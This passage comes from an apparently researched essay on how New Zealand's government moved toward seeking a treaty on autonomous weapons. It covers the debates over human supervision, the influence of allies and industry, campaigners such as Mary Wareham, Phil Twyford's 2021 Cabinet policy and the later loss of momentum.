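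The defence becomes much weaker once the weapon targets people on land. A programmer cannot describe a combatant as precisely as an incoming missile, and a person's status can change in a moment, as when a soldier surrenders. If the weapon makes a mistake, the supervisor has to notice it, understand it and intervene in time, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. In their July article, Winikoff and colleagues added that someone could disable the abort button, coerce the person in charge of it, or replace that person with a system that does nothing.

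The two sides disagreed less than the letter suggests. The same three academics did not want a ban to cover defensive systems that shoot down missiles, so they did not dispute the clearest case for supervision. The researchers also dismissed programmed constraints a little too quickly. Limits on place, time and type of target do not make anyone better at watching a screen, but they reduce the harm the weapon can do while the person is not paying attention. However, the sentence the letter quoted did not specify how tight the limits had to be or which targets were prohibited.

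Speakers at the 2018 talks had already shown why the phrase "on the loop" settled little. Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that opposes these weapons, told delegates on 11 April that such terms could not capture the nuances of controlling a weapon (ICRAC 2018). That August, delegates discussed a diagram of the stages at which people might exercise control, from research and testing to "use and abort". New Zealand's two safeguards operate near the beginning and at the very end of that sequence. In between, the machine selects and attacks targets, and New Zealand had said in 2016 that humans must keep control of these functions.

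In the passages campaigners quoted from his 2019 letters to the coalition and to Wareham, Peters promised that there would "always be meaningful human control" but did not address the points about speed and supervision. In July, Winikoff and colleagues were still complaining that the government had avoided taking a position and was proposing that a human with an abort button might be enough.

### Allies and industry

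In *New Zealand could take a global lead*, published in The Conversation in August 2021, University of Canterbury researchers Jeremy Moses, Geoffrey Ford and Sian Troath suggested that the government had two unstated reasons. Both are inferences about the obstacles Twyford faced that year, so applying them to McCully or Peters takes a further inference.

They considered military cooperation a major obstacle. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, and wanted systems that would let their forces coordinate more closely. If New Zealand led a movement to ban or regulate such systems, its military might be shut out of exercises that used them. The authors doubted that the foreign affairs or defence ministries would risk this while New Zealand was already under pressure to take a stronger stand against China.

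The fear is credible, because in 1986 the United States suspended its security commitments to New Zealand under the ANZUS alliance over the nuclear-free policy. But New Zealand kept that policy, and in 2018 it ratified the nuclear ban treaty despite American opposition. Autonomy may be harder to avoid than nuclear weapons, because New Zealand's forces could expect to find it in equipment they share with partners. A treaty on autonomous weapons could address this by allowing its members to conduct operations with countries that have not joined, as the cluster munition treaty explicitly does.

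Official documents support part of the explanation. In November 2021 Cabinet ministers noted that New Zealand's "close military partners" were pursuing some of these weapons, and that the weapons offered potential military benefits. They wanted new rules partly so that armed forces could realise those benefits. According to RNZ (2024), officials told ministers in January 2024 that New Zealand needed to preserve its access to technology relevant to "interoperability with security partners", meaning the ability to operate alongside them. Both documents are too late to prove what ministers thought before 2021, but the alliances had not changed much in the meantime, and officials had probably noticed the issue earlier. Cabinet's decision also suggests that the alliances were a stronger reason to oppose a blanket ban than to oppose a treaty combining prohibitions and rules.

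There is less evidence that industry influenced the government. Moses, Ford and Troath argued that New Zealand companies and universities were developing computer vision, robotics and swarm technology that other countries could use in weapons, and that the government would find it hard to regulate the weapons without holding back profitable research. They pointed to an existing dispute over the American military payloads that Rocket Lab, a US-owned company, launched from New Zealand. But the AI Forum of New Zealand, an industry body, supported the campaign for a ban, and the minute of the Cabinet decision does not mention commercial interests. The best evidence that industry mattered to the government comes from the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which in *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture* (2021) praised the effort to secure the technology industry's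 agreement to the new policy. Officials evidently wanted companies' support by then, but this does not show that companies had held the policy back under McCully or Peters.

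## Who pressed for a change, and what came of it?

A small coalition campaigned inside New Zealand from 2013 and for years got very little from ministers. In 2021 a new disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, took up the subject, and Cabinet agreed to seek a treaty, one of the coalition's two demands. It did not propose a national law, which was the other.

### A coalition with two demands

Peace Movement Aotearoa, a network of peace groups dating from 1981, helped found the global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and coordinated its New Zealand branch, ANZKRC. On 23 May 2013, the week before the UN Human Rights Council was due to consider a report on autonomous weapons, ANZKRC wrote to the foreign minister. According to Scoop's *Killer Robots Campaign and the UN Human Rights Council* (2013), the branch asked the government to explain its policy publicly and endorse the report's four recommendations.

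Six groups supported the coalition at that point, most of them religious or peace organisations. By August 2020 there were ten. The most useful addition was probably the AI Forum of New Zealand, because it represented an industry that wanted AI to succeed, whereas ministers could expect Quakers to oppose a new weapon. In May 2018 the Forum had made a milder request than the coalition's, recommending that New Zealand review its position and consider taking a more prominent part in the movement for a treaty.

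ANZKRC wanted a national policy leading to a law against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons in New Zealand. It also wanted the government to support the immediate start of treaty negotiations. The national law's big advantage was that no other country could block it. It would have done little about weapons built elsewhere, but it could have stopped New Zealand companies and universities from contributing to them.

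Munro reported that Mary Wareham, the New Zealander who coordinated the global campaign, had been a parliamentary researcher in Wellington before she moved to the United States to work on the campaign against landmines. Wareham had also coordinated New Zealand's own campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, and while running the global campaign she was advocacy director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch. She could therefore tell New Zealand audiences what their diplomats had said in Geneva and compare it with a disarmament record she knew firsthand.

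Wareham wrote for Human Rights Watch, compiled reports for the Campaign and gave interviews to New Zealand journalists. Similar complaints from different organisations therefore often came from her, which makes the criticism of New Zealand look more widespread than it was.

### Appeals to McCully and Peters

Peace Movement Aotearoa held a forum in Wellington in August 2015, with speakers from the New Zealand Red Cross and Article 36, a British group that had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Around the same time, the Otago Daily Times published Munro's feature quoting six academics and technologists based in New Zealand. The Campaign wrote that all six supported a pre-emptive ban.

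That was an exaggeration. All six worried about the weapons, but Munro does not quote any of them asking for a treaty. Paul Campbell, a Dunedin programmer, thought the weapons would make war politically easier for superpowers. Mark Sagar, an AI researcher at Auckland University, called them "a stupid and dangerous idea". The philosopher Charles Pigden argued that a machine able to tell the innocent from the guilty would probably need something like free will, in which case nobody could rely on it to obey the rules of war.

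The others had more mixed views on the weapons or the prospects for a ban. Colin Gavaghan of the University of Otago feared that governments would go to war more readily if none of their own soldiers could die, but he also thought that robots might commit fewer massacres because they felt no anger or fear. Andrew Colarik, a security researcher at Massey University, expected most armed forces to avoid the weapons, since commanders like to know who is accountable and hackers might turn the machines on their owners. If he was right, a ban was less urgent. Robert Patman, who studies international relations, thought the permanent members of the Security Council were unlikely to agree, though public pressure might eventually force governments to reach an agreement. Nearly all of these views were compatible with McCully's policy of waiting.

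The restored disarmament portfolio gave campaigners a minister to lobby. Thomas Nash, who had spoken for Article 36 at the 2015 forum, appealed to Winston Peters in April 2018, some weeks after Peters was named disarmament minister. In *The truly killer app literally kills*, Nash (2018) urged him to do everything he could to promote a treaty. Nash answered doubts that anyone would listen to New Zealand by saying that other countries were keen to have its support, and he recalled diplomats bumping fists after winning its vote at the United Nations. The story is good evidence that some countries valued New Zealand's support for a proposal, but it does not show that Russia or the United States would have cared.

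That August, the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked the government to announce its support for negotiations beginning in 2019. It reminded the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, that she had brought back the disarmament portfolio to make New Zealand's voice heard. It also pointed to Belgium, a NATO member, whose parliament had just asked its government to support an international ban and keep the weapons out of the Belgian army. AI researchers wrote separately to Peters in March 2019.

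On 2 May 2019, Wareham addressed a briefing on autonomous weapons held by Parliament's Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee. She asked New Zealand to lead the negotiation of a treaty that clearly prohibited the weapons, and suggested that Peters head the effort. Newshub quoted her as calling the country's existing position "meek and timid, weak and insufficient".

Peters did not take up the suggestion. RNZ reported that when a reporter raised it, he asked why the reporter was "being used as a conduit" when nobody had yet approached him about it. He offered to supply a paper but would not comment off the cuff on such a serious matter. The defence minister, Ron Mark, said he was personally uncomfortable with machines making life-or-death decisions and believed the government felt the same. He thought the public should debate the question. Mark's ethical view was close to Wareham's,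 but he did not conclude, as she did, that New Zealand should lead the work on a treaty.

How MPs reacted is less clear. Peace Movement Aotearoa recalled the following year that committee members had repeatedly urged New Zealand to take a principled position, but RNZ and Newshub did not mention this. The only MP outside the government quoted in RNZ's report was David Seymour, leader of the small ACT party, who joked that Peters would not know how to switch a killer robot on or off. The campaigners' account may still be right, since reporters tend to choose a joke over a committee's questions when deciding what to include. But the committee could only urge ministers to act, and according to the campaigners, nothing had changed by August 2020.

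Before the election, ANZKRC encouraged voters to ask the parties about both its demands. It also complained that the government had not produced the policy McCully promised in 2013, and had done little of the work with civil society that its own diplomats had recommended. On 10 December 2020, after the election, it launched a petition asking Parliament to pass a national law and to urge the government to support treaty negotiations.

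### Twyford's year

Labour won a majority in the October 2020 election and no longer needed New Zealand First, which lost all its seats, including those held by Peters and Mark. Twyford became disarmament minister in November and, unlike Peters, was not also foreign minister.

Twyford named autonomous weapons as a priority in a 2021 speech and spent much of that year consulting people about them. Human Rights Watch lists talks at universities, an expert symposium in April, a dialogue at Parliament in August, a youth consultation and conversations with New Zealand's main multilateral allies. Tech New Zealand's *Forming New Zealand's policy approach to autonomous weapons systems* (2021) advertised an evening in June for the minister and MFAT officials to hear the technology industry's views. After the Delta variant of Covid-19 arrived, much of this moved online, including the petition's handover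 to Twyford. Scoop's *New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* lists the handover for 29 September.

MFAT also commissioned a survey from the polling firm Colmar Brunton. Of 2,000 New Zealanders, 72 per cent opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war (81 per cent of women and 62 per cent of men). MFAT later reported that many of them worried about crossing a moral line. Twyford told the August dialogue that the survey also found strong support for government action to ban or limit the weapons.

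Twyford had said in a lecture at the University of Otago that the government opposed all autonomous weapons in principle but had to compromise in practice, according to *Peace-loving Professor Pans Parliamentarian for Lukewarm Take on KILLER ROBOTS*, a report in the student magazine Critic. When the magazine asked about disarmament at home, he replied that his role was "purely international", so he was unlikely to support ANZKRC's proposal for a national law.

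### What Cabinet changed and what it kept

Cabinet's External Relations and Security Committee, with Ardern in the chair, adopted the policy on 16 November 2021. Twyford announced it two weeks later.

| Issue | Before 2021 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| New law | No call for a ban or a treaty; Peters relied on existing law | Advocate a legally binding instrument |
| Prohibition | Officials told MPs in 2019 that they wanted an implicit ban made explicit | Pursue an express prohibition on systems too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal or ethical requirements |
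| Human role | "Meaningful human control", perhaps through a person on the loop | "Sufficient human control or oversight" throughout a weapon's life |
| Weapons reviews | Diplomats called them necessary but insufficient in 2017 | Support efforts to strengthen them |
| Non-binding measures | Helped to adopt and develop the guiding principles | Support them as interim steps that do not rule out a treaty |
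| Where to negotiate | Mainly the CCW | The CCW and any other credible forum |
| National law | None | None proposed |

The commitment to a binding instrument was the main change, because ministers and diplomats had spent eight years avoiding a choice between a treaty and something weaker. Being open to other forums mattered almost as much, because the CCW's consensus rule lets any one state block an agreement. New Zealand had gone outside the CCW once before, to negotiate the ban on cluster munitions.

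The wording on human control, however, became slightly weaker. In 2017 New Zealand had said that every use of lethal force required meaningful human control. Cabinet would accept "control or oversight", and oversight could arguably be provided by a supervisor with an abort button, the arrangement the AI researchers had objected to in 2019.

Ministers also continued to take military partners into account. According to Inside Government, Twyford said the policy was consistent with "maintaining interoperability with key defence partners" and would leave the technology sector free to pursue peaceful uses of AI. RNZ's *Where does NZ stand on killer drones?* (2025) described Cabinet's caveats as allowing the Defence Force to keep working with American and Australian technology.

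The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the policy but was unhappy that Cabinet had not mentioned weapons that target people. The omission matters because Cabinet's prohibition depends on whether people can predict and control a weapon, so it might not cover a machine that reliably found and killed enemy soldiers, which many campaigners would still consider wrong. Campaigners also wanted a national law, and feared that military powers would use non-binding measures to delay a treaty. Human Rights Watch was more generous and called the decision a commitment "to a ban", although Cabinet had agreed to seek a ban on only some of the weapons.

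### Why it happened in 2021

Eight years of campaigning cannot by themselves explain the timing, because ANZKRC had asked Peters in 2018 for much the same things it asked Twyford for in 2021. Its influence is easier to see in the consultation, where Wareham and other campaigners spoke at the minister's events. Twyford also thanked the international Campaign for "making the case for action", but this is weak evidence of influence because ministers often thank campaigners. Cabinet's decision is better evidence, since Cabinet accepted the demand for a treaty, which dozens of other governments were also making, but passed over a national law, the local campaign's most distinctive proposal.

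Public opinion probably did not force the change either. MFAT commissioned the survey once the policy process was under way, so the result helped Twyford make the case but did not start the work. In August 2021, University of Canterbury researchers found little evidence that public opinion would sway a "conservative and watchful" government, in an article that also appeared on RNZ as *NZ could take a global lead*. Cabinet adopted the new policy three months later, so the researchers had been too pessimistic, but they were right that allies and industry would limit it.

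Events abroad had more effect on the content of the policy. Reaching Critical Will's *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons* records that the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended new limits and prohibitions in May 2021, partly because of the weapons' unpredictability. Cabinet's plan to prohibit the unpredictable weapons and regulate the rest looks much like this advice, but without the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people. The CCW's review conference that December also gave ministers a deadline, and they agreed to seek a "forward-leaning mandate" there. But many other governments had the same advice and deadline and did not change their positions.

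Twyford's appointment as minister best explains the timing. Cabinet acted within about a year of it, and Human Rights Watch credited him with driving the work, even though it had every reason to credit the campaign. Having a minister in the portfolio had not been enough, since Peters had held it for two and a half years. Later events make it less likely that Peters had been blocking a treaty and that his departure mattered more than Twyford's arrival.

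### Peters returns, and the policy stays

Peters became foreign minister again in late 2023, in a National-led coalition that did not appoint a disarmament minister. In January 2024 that government reconfirmed the 2021 policy. If Peters had firmly opposed a treaty, he could easily have dropped the policy then, so in 2019 he was perhaps more uninterested than hostile.

MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a statement to the Geneva talks, called support for prohibition and regulation New Zealand's "long-standing position", although the commitment to seek a treaty was little more than two years old. The concern with human control dated back to 2014. MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024) also said that weapons reviews were "insufficient on their own", as diplomats had said in 2017, and that a blanket ban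 would not be constructive or gain broad support at that time.

The government later put less effort into its policy on autonomous weapons. A working group of officials and outside experts, set up in 2022, met only a few times before the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade suspended it in 2024. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who has taken part in the UN discussions, told RNZ in March 2025 that New Zealand was "less and less engaged". Todd McClay, the associate foreign minister, disputed this. In July 2026 the ministry still stated its commitment to binding rules on its website. But that November, talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended with only a pledge to develop new rules within two years, which Reuters described as a watered-down agreement.
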